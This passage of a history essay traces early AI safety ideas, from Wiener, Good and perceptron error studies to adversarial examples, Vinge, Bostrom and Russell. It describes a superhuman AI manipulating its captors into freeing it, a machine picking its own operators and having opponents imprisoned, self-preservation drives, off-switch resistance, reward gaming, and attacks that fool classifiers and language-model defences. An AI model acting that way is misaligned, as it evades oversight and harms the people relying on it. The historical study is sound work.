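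Samuel had not changed his mind almost twenty years later, when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s. In draft comments written at Stanford University, Samuel (1981) said that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Yet he endorsed Wiener's statement in the earlier paper that the danger from machines was not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". A misspecified objective fits that description very well. Samuel accepted the danger in those terms but apparently did not see that much of Wiener's 1960 article was about the same thing.

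Others had made Samuel's argument before him. Good recalled in 1962 that people at computing conferences around 1950 had often repeated the cliché that a computer can only carry out its program, unless it breaks down. He thought the cliché had been useful for explaining the computers of that time.

Other people in computing were also discussing public attitudes. A bibliography that Ptak (2011) reproduces lists "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines", a paper by Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The paper is dated 30 September 1960, so soon after Samuel's reply that Armer had probably written most of it beforehand. Burck (1964) opened *Will the computer outwit man?*, an October 1964 feature in *Fortune* magazine, with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, by the historian Hong (2004), begins with Wiener's article.

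No technical work is known to have grown out of the exchange. The closest work, Samuel's precautions against a reversed sign and a meaningless score, was in print before Wiener gave his lecture. In his second checkers paper, Samuel described a new scoring method, better learning from recorded games and ways of searching further ahead, all meant to make the program play better.

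## Were the errors of trained networks treated as a safety problem?

The quarrel between Wiener and Samuel led to no known research, but the ordinary mistakes of trained machines got plenty of attention. Mathematicians proved theorems about these mistakes and engineers measured them, though in the 1960s hardly any of these researchers described them as a danger.

### What a perceptron cannot learn

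Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons* in 1969. People remember it mostly for "exclusive or", a problem that a single threshold unit cannot solve because the four conditions on its weights and threshold contradict one another. Adding one suitable association unit solves the problem, so the result has little bearing on Rosenblatt's machines, which had hundreds.

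Minsky and Papert asked how much of the retina an association unit has to see. One of their main examples was parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of active points is odd. On a retina of n points, they proved, at least one association unit must have connections to all n. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that no association unit sees more than k points and that some set of weights solves the problem.
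2. Parity depends only on how many points are active, not on which ones. Rearranging the points therefore gives another solution, and so does averaging the weighted sum over all possible rearrangements.
3. The average depends only on m, the number of active points. After a random rearrangement, the chance that j particular points are all active is proportional to m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1). Since no unit sees more than k points, the average is a polynomial in m with no power higher than k.
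4. This polynomial must be at or below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, at or below it when m is 2, and so on up to n. A polynomial that crosses a level n times must contain a power of at least n, so k is at least n.

Exclusive or is the case n = 2. Minsky and Papert also proved that if each unit receives input from only a limited number of points, a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure on a large retina is in one piece.

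An engineer could use such a theorem as a safety warning, because it identifies tasks that no amount of training will make the machine do reliably. Minsky and Papert presented it as mathematics. Their chapters deal with geometry, the size of the weights and learning time, and they complained that people had made large claims for learning machines without a theory of what the machines could do. They did not discuss what might happen if somebody relied on a perceptron for a task it could not learn.

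Rosenblatt's own group had approached the perceptron's limits in the same spirit. In a volume that Rosenblatt edited in 1963, Carl Kesler and George Nagy reported a simulation of a threshold unit with five inputs. They took 64 sets of ten patterns and tried all 1,024 ways of dividing each set into two classes. The unit learned 3,186 of the 65,536 divisions, or about 5%. Many of the failures were unavoidable. In half of the sets, either every pattern had one active input or every pattern had four. Only five different patterns of each kind exist, so these sets contained repeats. No machine could learn a division that put the same pattern in both classes, and at most 32 of the 1,024 divisions of such a set avoid this. Kesler and Nagy weren't worried about the failures. They wanted to know whether a perceptron learns faster with inputs of 0 and 1 or of −1 and +1.

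### Reading aerial photographs

People who interpreted aerial photographs had more reason to care about errors. Albert Murray, an engineer at the Buffalo laboratory where Rosenblatt had invented the perceptron, tested the Mark I on simplified photo-interpretation tasks. For each test, *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961) gives a detection rate, the share of targets the machine responded to, and a false-alarm rate, the share of other images it responded to. Murray added that he did not mean "target" as a military term, although his targets included a ship and an aircraft inside a revetment (a protective embankment).

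| Target | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Letter X, among nine other letters | 100% | 59% |
| X-shaped cross, among other shapes | 100% | 17% |
| Ship against a cluttered background | 83% | 12% |
| Aircraft in a revetment | 92% | 6% |

In the first test the machine classified every E and every O as an X, but only one K in ten, so its mistakes were nothing like those a human reader would make. The better results for the ship and the aircraft are less impressive than they look because they came from simplified images. The Mark I registered only 400 points and no shades of grey, which reduced an ordinary aerial photograph to a jumble of black spots. Murray's team therefore traced the objects from photographs, filled in the outlines and showed the machine these silhouettes, 12 times each.

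Murray considered the false alarms uncomfortably frequent and tried two remedies. First, he had the machine look at each image in four positions before answering, and false alarms for the cross fell from 27% to 3% in one test. Second, he trained the machine not to respond to some of the other shapes. He saw that this training could never be complete, because non-targets vary so much that the machine could be shown only a small sample and would have to generalize about what to ignore. He also remarked that in some practical circumstances people might accept many false alarms in return for very reliable detection, which is as close as he came to discussing the consequences of an error.

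The consequences of errors were clearer at the US National Photographic Interpretation Center, which had found the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) uses declassified files to trace the centre's interest in the perceptron. Staff had worked enormous amounts of overtime to keep up with the film, and new satellites were about to send back much more. In 1963 John Cain, the centre's head of research and development, wanted a machine to take over the first look at photographs that showed no change or repeated what interpreters had already seen.

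In that job, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of an interpreter's time. A miss is much worse, because a person might never check a photograph the machine has set aside. Cain's staff wrote in June 1963 that people could teach such machines to recognise a pattern "with a high degree of reliability", but that the machines all needed images of a standard size and orientation. By January 1966 the centre had changed its mind. It signed a contract for research on target recognition that left out the perceptron, because it judged that all existing prototypes had "serious deficiencies" compared with what the work would require.

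Money was a problem too. A heavily censored CIA file, *Report on Perceptron (Sanitized) and Conflex (Sanitized) Concerning Automated Image Recognition*, compares two projects and notes that one was to end in June because the Navy could no longer pay for it. The centre had given up on the machines three years before the publication of Minsky and Papert's book, which O'Connor blames for the long pause in perceptron research that followed. It judged them against a task in which errors mattered and declined to use them. No one at the centre seems to have called that a safety decision, though a safety engineer would have made it in much the same way.

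Researchers were also learning how to measure errors accurately. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962), a paper from Bell Laboratories, treats designing a recognition machine from sample patterns and testing the finished machine as separate processes. In *Data Reduction Using Information Theoretic Techniques*, Hughes and Lebo studied devices for interpreting reconnaissance photographs. They warned that designers often had too little data, and recommended using formulas from sampling theory to keep track of the resulting error. Such precautions help detect a machine that has merely memorised its examples, but they don't help if all the training and testing photographs share the same accidental feature.

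### The network that was supposed to find tanks

In a well-known story about this kind of accident, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network correctly classifies the photographs that the researchers kept back for a test, but it fails on a new batch. Somebody then notices that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

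Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions of the tank story. They differ on whether it happened in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, whether the tanks were American or Soviet, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. None of them cites a report of the experiment.

The earliest printed version of the tank story that Gwern found is in a 1992 article by two critics of AI, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer. They set it "in the early days of the perceptron" and called it a legend. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story that year in a revised edition of his book *What Computers Can't Do*, without calling it a legend. The 1972 edition doesn't contain it. A BBC television series had included a similar story in November 1991. In *Detecting Tanks*, jefftk thought that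 the final report on a widely used collection of images might describe the original study, but dropped the idea because the 1992 article was too early. If the experiment took place in the 1960s, the first known printed account appeared about thirty years later.

There was real research on recognising tanks at the time. Kanal and Randall built a system at the Philco Corporation for the Army to find complex targets in aerial photographs, and described it in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964). Its first level makes many small decisions about local features, and its second level combines them. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough on tanks for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither he nor the paper mentions an embarrassing failure.

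This system would also have had trouble learning the brightness of the sky, because it first applied a Laplacian, which in its simplest form replaces the value p of each point with p minus the average of its neighbours. If a sunny day adds the same amount c to every point, then (p + c) − (average + c) = p − average, and the extra light disappears. A report of about 1960, which SRI (2021) has put online, describes similar work at what was then the Stanford Research Institute on eliminating the grey scale from aerial photographs before a recognition machine processed them. But a Laplacian preserves edges, and sunshine also makes shadows with sharp edges. The use of a Laplacian is therefore stronger evidence against the versions about brightness than against the Dreyfus version, in which the network had learned to recognise shadows.

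The most likely source of the story is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email that Gwern quotes, Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on training a "random net" to detect tanks. After the talk, he had said that one picture had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and that the net had perhaps learned only to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had checked this.

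Gwern suggests that Fredkin was listening to Kanal and Randall, and that his question came to be told as fact as people repeated it. The second claim is easy to believe. The first is weaker, because Kanal said that his group had set its weights by statistical methods and not by repeated training, so "random net" would be an odd name for their system. Kanal and Randall were also not the only candidates. *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, released by the CIA, lists a learning program and experiments on telling tanks from their background. Fredkin was also remembering something from fifty years before.

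So there is fair evidence that someone in the 1960s saw how a network could pass its test for the wrong reason, but no good evidence that this ever happened with a tank detector. Minsky described a similar mistake in a 2011 interview. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to separate the two sets, and his friend confirmed that the perceptron had used them. This account is also a late recollection, but it is better evidence because it comes from the person who found the fault.

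Networks do make this kind of mistake. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has described photographing 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and finding that his network was telling them apart by the bubbles. Gwern nevertheless argues that writers on AI safety should stop telling the tank story, partly because it makes neural networks look like toys and partly because a badly chosen reward is the greater danger. More varied data can correct a network that relies on bubbles, but a network with the wrong reward does more harm as it gets better at obtaining that reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the tank story in his 2008 writing on AI as a global risk, warning that it "might or might not be fact".

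### Donald Michie and the human window

By the early 1980s, Donald Michie, a prominent researcher, was calling the products of machine learning dangerous. He had worked at Bletchley Park with Turing and Good, and in the early 1960s he had built a matchbox machine that learned to play noughts and crosses from its wins and losses. He argued that people should be able to follow a machine's decision rules and carry them out in their heads. He called the range of rules that meet this condition the "human window". A rule falls outside it if it is too big to memorise or needs too much calculation.

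Michie took much of his evidence from chess endings, where a computer can work out the right move in every position. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had done this for king and queen against king and rook, described in textbooks as an easy win for the queen. The grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen's side against Thompson's database and failed on his first attempt to win within the fifty moves allowed. The computer defended with moves that looked absurd to a chess player, and the database contained no explanation of them.

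The database was produced by exhaustive calculation, without any learning, but the same difficulty arose with Ross Quinlan's learning program ID3. Quinlan used it to produce decision trees for chess endings of king and rook against king and knight. A decision tree classifies a position through a series of questions. The trees were fast and accurate, but chess experts couldn't understand them.

*Mismatch Between Machine Representations and Human Concepts: Dangers and Remedies*, a 1983 report for the European Commission by Danny Kopec and Michie, discussed control rooms, where, unlike in chess, people can die if a machine is hard to understand. Its cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators misunderstood what the plant was doing, and an automated mill at the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands, where operators became so unsure of when to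 step in that they sometimes left their posts. Neither system was a learning machine, but Kopec and Michie argued that machine-made rules would make this kind of confusion more common. Wiener had raised the same difficulty in 1960, when he wrote that an off switch is useless to people who don't know when to press it.

Michie also had a remedy, which his student Alen Shapiro developed under the name "structured induction". An expert first breaks the problem into smaller ones that make sense to people, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The program then learns a small tree for each. The trees stay readable, but the method needs an expert who can divide up the problem, and people find that hard to do for handwriting or faces. In 1988 Michie proposed grading learning systems by whether people can understand what they have learned. A system meets the weak criterion if it gets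 better at its task, the strong one if it also puts what it has learned into explicit symbols, and the "ultra-strong" one if it also teaches people to do the task better. A neural network meets only the weak criterion, because its knowledge is a list of weights.

### Networks in aircraft, hospitals and pipelines

Interest in neural networks was growing again in 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators published two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing*. The most influential chapter, by Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, explained how to train a network with extra layers by passing the error backwards through it, and used the exclusive-or function as an early example. The other chapters cover subjects such as memory, reading, the past tense of English verbs and the brain, but none is about safety. The closest topic is "graceful degradation",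 which means that damage to a network reduces its performance only slightly. *Parallel Distributed Processing* lists this among the attractions of neural networks, as Rosenblatt had.

Once companies and agencies wanted to use networks in earnest, safety engineers had to decide what evidence would justify using them. Their usual methods did not suit networks. DO-178B, the 1992 standard for aircraft software, called for developers to trace every part of a program to a written requirement and, for the most critical software, to test every decision in the code. No single weight in a network corresponds to a requirement. The code that runs a network also contains hardly any decisions, since it does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so one test can run nearly all of that code but reveal almost nothing about how the network will behave on a different input.

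NASA faced these problems with an experimental F-15 fighter whose neural networks were meant to help a pilot keep control after damage. *Verification and Validation of Neural Networks for Aerospace Systems* (2002), by Dale Mackall, Stacy Nelson and Johann Schumann, deals separately with networks trained before flight and networks that keep learning during it. Engineers can freeze a pre-trained network and test it over the whole range of flight conditions. That doesn't work for a network that keeps learning, because it changes after the tests. Schumann and Pramod Gupta therefore worked on a monitor that estimates during the flight how far to trust the network's output. The monitor helps only if an ordinary controller is ready to take over when the estimate is low.

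Christopher Bishop proposed a different check for industrial plants in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). His example was a network that worked out how much oil, water and gas was flowing through a pipeline. He also estimated from the training data how common each kind of input was. If this estimated density, p(x), fell below a set limit for a new input x, the system would warn that the input was unlike the training data. This would detect an unfamiliar mixture in the pipe. Detecting unfamiliar inputs becomes much harder when each one consists of thousands of numbers, because even a large collection of examples then covers only a small fraction of the possibilities. The check also would not have helped with the chorales, where nothing about the new pages was unusual.

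Regulators had taken notice by 2001, when Britain's Health and Safety Executive published Paulo Lisboa's review, *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks*. Two years later, *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, by Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York, set out what a developer would have to show, including predictable behaviour and tolerance of faulty inputs. Kurd and Kelly favoured networks that people can translate into rules, much as Michie would have, so that developers could argue that these requirements were met. This limited the method to fairly small networks doing well-understood jobs.

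In medicine, one way around the problem was to give the network a minor role. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration approved PAPNET, which used neural networks to examine cervical smears, but only for rechecking slides that technicians had already passed as normal. If the network missed something, the patient was no worse off than without the recheck.

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The neural network did best. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, it ranked them correctly about 86% of the time, against 77% for a simple statistical formula. But the researchers decided not to use it. A rule-learning program trained on the same data had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

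The rule was true of the records because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. If hospitals had used a model with this rule to decide whom to send home, some asthmatics might have died. The network had presumably learned the same thing, and the researchers could have corrected it for asthma. But they worried that it might have learned other rules of this kind that nobody knew about, so they chose the less accurate formula, which they could read. Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, and several colleagues described the episode in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

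This case shows the fault that the tank story is supposed to illustrate, in which a network does well on its test photographs for a reason that would fail in use. But it has named participants and published results, and the possible harm was to patients. It also counts against Gwern's view that such faults tend to correct themselves as new errors come in, because here each new error would have been a sick person sent home. By the 1990s, some researchers were treating the errors of trained networks as a safety problem and giving up accuracy because of it.

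Few people treated the errors of trained networks as a safety problem. In 1994 Fernando Pereira, a specialist in language processing, wrote on an internet forum about computer risks that the evaluation of complex statistical models was still very much an open question, "let alone certification and legal standing". He meant all models trained from data, not just neural networks. He also asked in the message whether anyone knew if the tank story was true.

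### Errors that somebody wants

All of this work assumed that errors happen by accident. The software engineer David Parnas describes an early disagreement about that assumption in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM). In 1967 he helped examine a thesis about a program that was supposed to understand drawings and questions about them. Parnas asked to try it and repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. The supervisor, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, answered that "the system was not designed for antagonistic users". The program worked by rules of thumb, but Parnas makes a related complaint that programs that learn may go wrong because their experience was incomplete or biased.

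Rosenblatt's group had considered whether chance could disrupt a perceptron, but not whether someone might disrupt it deliberately. Some critics of a four-layer perceptron had objected that if it ran for long enough, a "disruptive" series of images was sure to appear and push it out of the state it had settled into. In the 1963 volume, the mathematician Harry Kesten answered them with a proof about images that arrive at random. He showed that if each image is shown for a short enough time, the machine will very probably stay close to its predicted course over any fixed period. The proof does not cover images that someone has chosen.

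Spam forced researchers to consider users who deliberately try to fool a learning system. By the early 2000s many email filters learned from examples which words were typical of junk mail, and spammers reworded their messages to get past them. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues treated this as a game in which the spammer looks for the easiest change that will get a message through, and the filter is adjusted in advance to catch it. Their solution assumes that each side knows more about the other than real opponents do. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed that adding 150 or fewer innocent words to each message could get half of the blocked spam past a filter.

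In the 2006 paper *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Marco Barreno and colleagues distinguished attacks that corrupt the examples a machine learns from and attacks that look for mistakes in a trained machine. For the first kind, they considered using prior assumptions to limit how far the training examples can sway the machine, and for the second, making a mail filter's behaviour less predictable. Neither was a complete answer, because a machine that is harder to sway also learns less from honest examples, and an unpredictable filter makes more mistakes with legitimate mail.

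The weakness also affected the best image-recognition networks of the day, not only spam filters and other fairly simple systems. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that they could make these networks give wrong answers by changing a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. The altered pictures, soon known as adversarial examples, often also fooled other networks that had learned from different data. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks on simpler classifiers and small networks a few months earlier.

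A single artificial neuron is enough to show how this can happen, as Ian Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out a year later. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, which changes the weighted sum by:

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an attacker can change the sum by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the sum by about 0.1, a hundredth as much. Testing a network with random noise, or on any number of ordinary photographs, would not have revealed the weakness.

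Robustness was still an open problem in 2026. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recently published defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

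## Does today's safety research descend from the early warnings?

Researchers studied the errors of trained networks, with interruptions, from the 1960s to the 2010s. But for almost thirty years after Good's 1965 essay, few AI researchers wrote about losing control of machines, and the writers who did most to revive the subject worked outside AI laboratories.

### The 1970s and 1980s

Good kept returning to the problem. lukeprog quotes a 1970 article in which Good proposed an association to study the ultraintelligent machine and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. No such association is known from the 1970s. Good also explained that an off switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators and choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed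 or even imprisoned. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. In 1982 he suggested again that people might build the machine first and then ask it for help, this time with the unsolved problems of ethics.

Good did have readers. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival might depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might take over and make people redundant. The first of these claims repeats the opening of Good's essay almost word for word. But Lukasiewicz concluded only that nobody could predict what such a machine would do.

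The main AI conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), first met in 1969. Its agenda included social effects by 1973, when Oscar Firschein and colleagues presented a poll of specialists on when various AI products would arrive and how they would affect society. No session on loss of control is known from the 1970s or 1980s, though nobody seems to have searched all the proceedings for one. Good's 1982 paper, "Ethical Machines", did appear in a volume from a series of AI workshops that Donald Michie helped to run. The other items on lukeprog's timeline between 1966 and 1988 are novels, popular books and articles outside the technical literature.

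Some computer scientists organised against a danger from AI in the 1980s. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility opposed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous vehicles and computerised battle management. Its main concern was reliability, because such systems would fail in situations their designers had not foreseen.

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the best-known critic of AI in these years. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists expected such programs to treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them, because those tasks require an understanding that comes only from living a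 human life.

This worry was about what people would give up and did not depend on machines becoming very capable. Weizenbaum came closer to the concern about control when he wrote about programs that had been added to so many times that nobody understood them anymore. He quoted Wiener's 1960 warning that people may understand a machine too late to correct it, and wrote that what Wiener had thought possible had already happened.

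Wiener's warning thus reached at least one prominent computer scientist, Weizenbaum, but he applied it to ordinary programs. He wanted people to refuse certain uses of computers, which gave engineers no research problem. John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop, answered with a hostile review, "An Unreasonable Book". No research on controlling learning machines is known to have come out of the dispute.

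### From Good to Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, brought Good's argument to a new audience. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge quoted Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine and the sentence about its being docile. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or robins.

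Vinge then argued against two safeguards. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In half a minute of the masters' thinking, the prisoner would have about a year, and could eventually offer "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. The other safeguard was to build rules into the machine, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines.

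The quotation shows that Vinge had read Good by 1993, and Good may have influenced him earlier. Vinge clearly remembered hearing in the 1960s about Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which tells us to treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He couldn't find where Good had published it and asked readers for help. But he had also been writing stories about enhanced intelligence since 1966, and his list of sources includes a great deal of science fiction, so Good may have given him the idea or only expressed well an idea he already had. The list contains nothing by Wiener or Turing. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge still put Good's essay first among the readings on what would follow if AI research succeeded.

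Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that he decided to work on the subject as a teenager, after reading a passage in a collection of Vinge's stories. His 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk cites Good's 1965 essay for the idea that a machine might improve itself very fast. The idea of an intelligence explosion can therefore be traced from Good to the first organisation devoted to the safety of superhuman AI.

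The idea that the machine's goals must be controlled has no such line of descent. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI as quickly as possible, because he believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what was right. In blog posts of 2008, he recalled that he had begun to study the machine's goals as a precaution, in case that belief was wrong, and had gradually come to see them as the main problem. There is no known evidence that, when he changed his mind, he had read the 1959 lecture in which Good remarked on the machines' aim. He seems to have discovered the problem himself, and his colleagues later learned that Good had stated it first.

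Part of the evidence is missing. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both took part in the extropians mailing list, a forum launched in 1991 for people interested in radical technological change. According to lukeprog, members proposed many ideas there that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others later developed in public. He believed that the messages from before 1998 were private, but a commenter found that the available archive also covered 1996 and 1997. It still leaves out the first years, when somebody may have introduced Good's or Wiener's warnings to the list.

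Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the concern to a much larger public. He quoted Good's definition in the first chapter and suggested that Good may have been the first to set out the essential features of an intelligence explosion. He also complained that most of the AI pioneers had given no serious thought to safety. Much of his case for danger rests on other ideas. He argued that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He also developed an idea from a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Good's 1970 story about the operators had touched on self-preservation, but Omohundro turned it into a general argument.

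### Separate starts inside AI research

Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, had meanwhile tried to make safety a technical problem. In *The First Law of Robotics*, they warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers had some credible way of making them safe. They imagined a software robot that deletes irreplaceable files when told to free some disk space, and another robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy road.

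Their agent was a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a goal. They gave it two kinds of constraint:

- *dont-disturb(C)*: if condition C holds at the start, it must hold after every step.
- *restore(C)*: if C holds at the start, it must hold again at the end, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

The first kind overrides human orders, and the second gives way to them. Before adding an action, the planner checks whether it would break a *dont-disturb* constraint. If the constraint protects files without a backup, for example, the planner must copy such a file to tape before deleting it. If it can't, it must look for another plan, and if there is none, refuse the order.

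Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about its surroundings and that only the agent changes them. The agent doesn't learn, so their method doesn't show how to constrain a machine whose behaviour comes from training. They took the problem from Asimov. They also cite Nancy Leveson's 1986 survey of software safety, but nothing by Wiener or Good. The robot that frees disk space by destroying files is nevertheless an example of the literal obedience Wiener had warned about.

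Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni called their 1994 paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, "a call to arms", but few researchers responded. Pynadath and Tambe (2001) published a reply, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, seven years later. Etzioni and Milind Tambe then both joined the panel that made the profession's first known collective assessment of concerns about controlling AI.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up this panel in 2008 while president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI described the panel's task as addressing the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI's long-term future. One group reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, another studied nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal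 use, and a third considered law and ethics. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Some panel members thought the idea of an explosion needed a better definition. The group on long-term questions wanted scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. It also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, "to minimize unexpected outcomes". Panel members presented their conclusions at IJCAI in July 2009.

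The panel's members clearly knew Good's argument, and Horvitz told a journalist about Good that year, but they mostly didn't believe it. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. He reported that a good fraction of researchers came to feel differently within about five years, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. On his account, this progress did more to change their minds than any early text.

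According to Horvitz (2014), the panel's work led to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running review of AI's effects.

### From Wiener to Russell

Wiener's name became prominent in technical safety research through Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1995, in the first edition of the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, Russell had asked what would happen if AI succeeded. The 2010 edition quotes Good on the ultraintelligent machine and discusses Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, so Russell knew that line of argument well.

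In a 2014 discussion on the website Edge, Russell argued that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible for them. He compared this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. Wiener had used the first two, but so have many other people. Russell credited the substantial arguments about AI risk to Omohundro, Bostrom and others.

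Two years later, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues opened "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" with Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine. In their model, a person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. The same group studied whether such a robot would let somebody switch it off, in a paper that quotes Turing's 1951 remark about turning off the power.

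Suppose the robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which the robot doesn't know. If it acts at once, it can expect E[U], the average over the possible values. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and the person stops it only when U is negative, it can expect:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

For example, the value of the robot's action, U, might be 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, but waiting has an expected value of 7, because the person stops the action when U is −20. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting. The argument also depends on the person reliably knowing which case is the bad one.

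Wiener gave the group a clear statement of the problem, but the technique came from a method for inferring a reward from behaviour. Russell and Andrew Ng had published it in 2000, partly to model how animals and people learn. Wiener's 1964 proposal for an expert critic broadly resembles Russell's approach, but no known evidence shows that Russell took the approach from him.

Russell discussed Wiener's 1960 article at more length in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he rejected the practice of giving machines fixed objectives. He may have read Wiener many years earlier, but the order in which the names appear in his work suggests that later writers persuaded him and that he then found Wiener had put the point best. He and his co-author Andrew Critch later put the early warnings and recent work in separate paragraphs. The first ends with Good in 1966, and the earliest work cited in the second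 is from 2001.

### What "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites

Six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published the paper that did most to present safety as ordinary machine learning research. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used the example of a cleaning robot to explain five problems:

- It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to work.
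- If people reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision.
- It may behave badly where people can't afford to check often enough, for instance by throwing out something that belongs to somebody.
- It may put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to clean.
- Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), a critique that compares three of these problems with real cases, calls the scheme commonly cited.

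The paper cites nothing by Turing, Wiener, Good or Samuel. Of its 170 references, 14 are from before 1990. Nine of these are on statistics or econometrics, the oldest from 1923. The others are a survey on detecting changes in signals, two papers by Ray Solomonoff on prediction, an essay by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes on representing knowledge, and Charles Goodhart's study of monetary policy. Goodhart had observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Amodei and colleagues could therefore learn from an economist that a measure of success may stop working when a machine optimizes it heavily.

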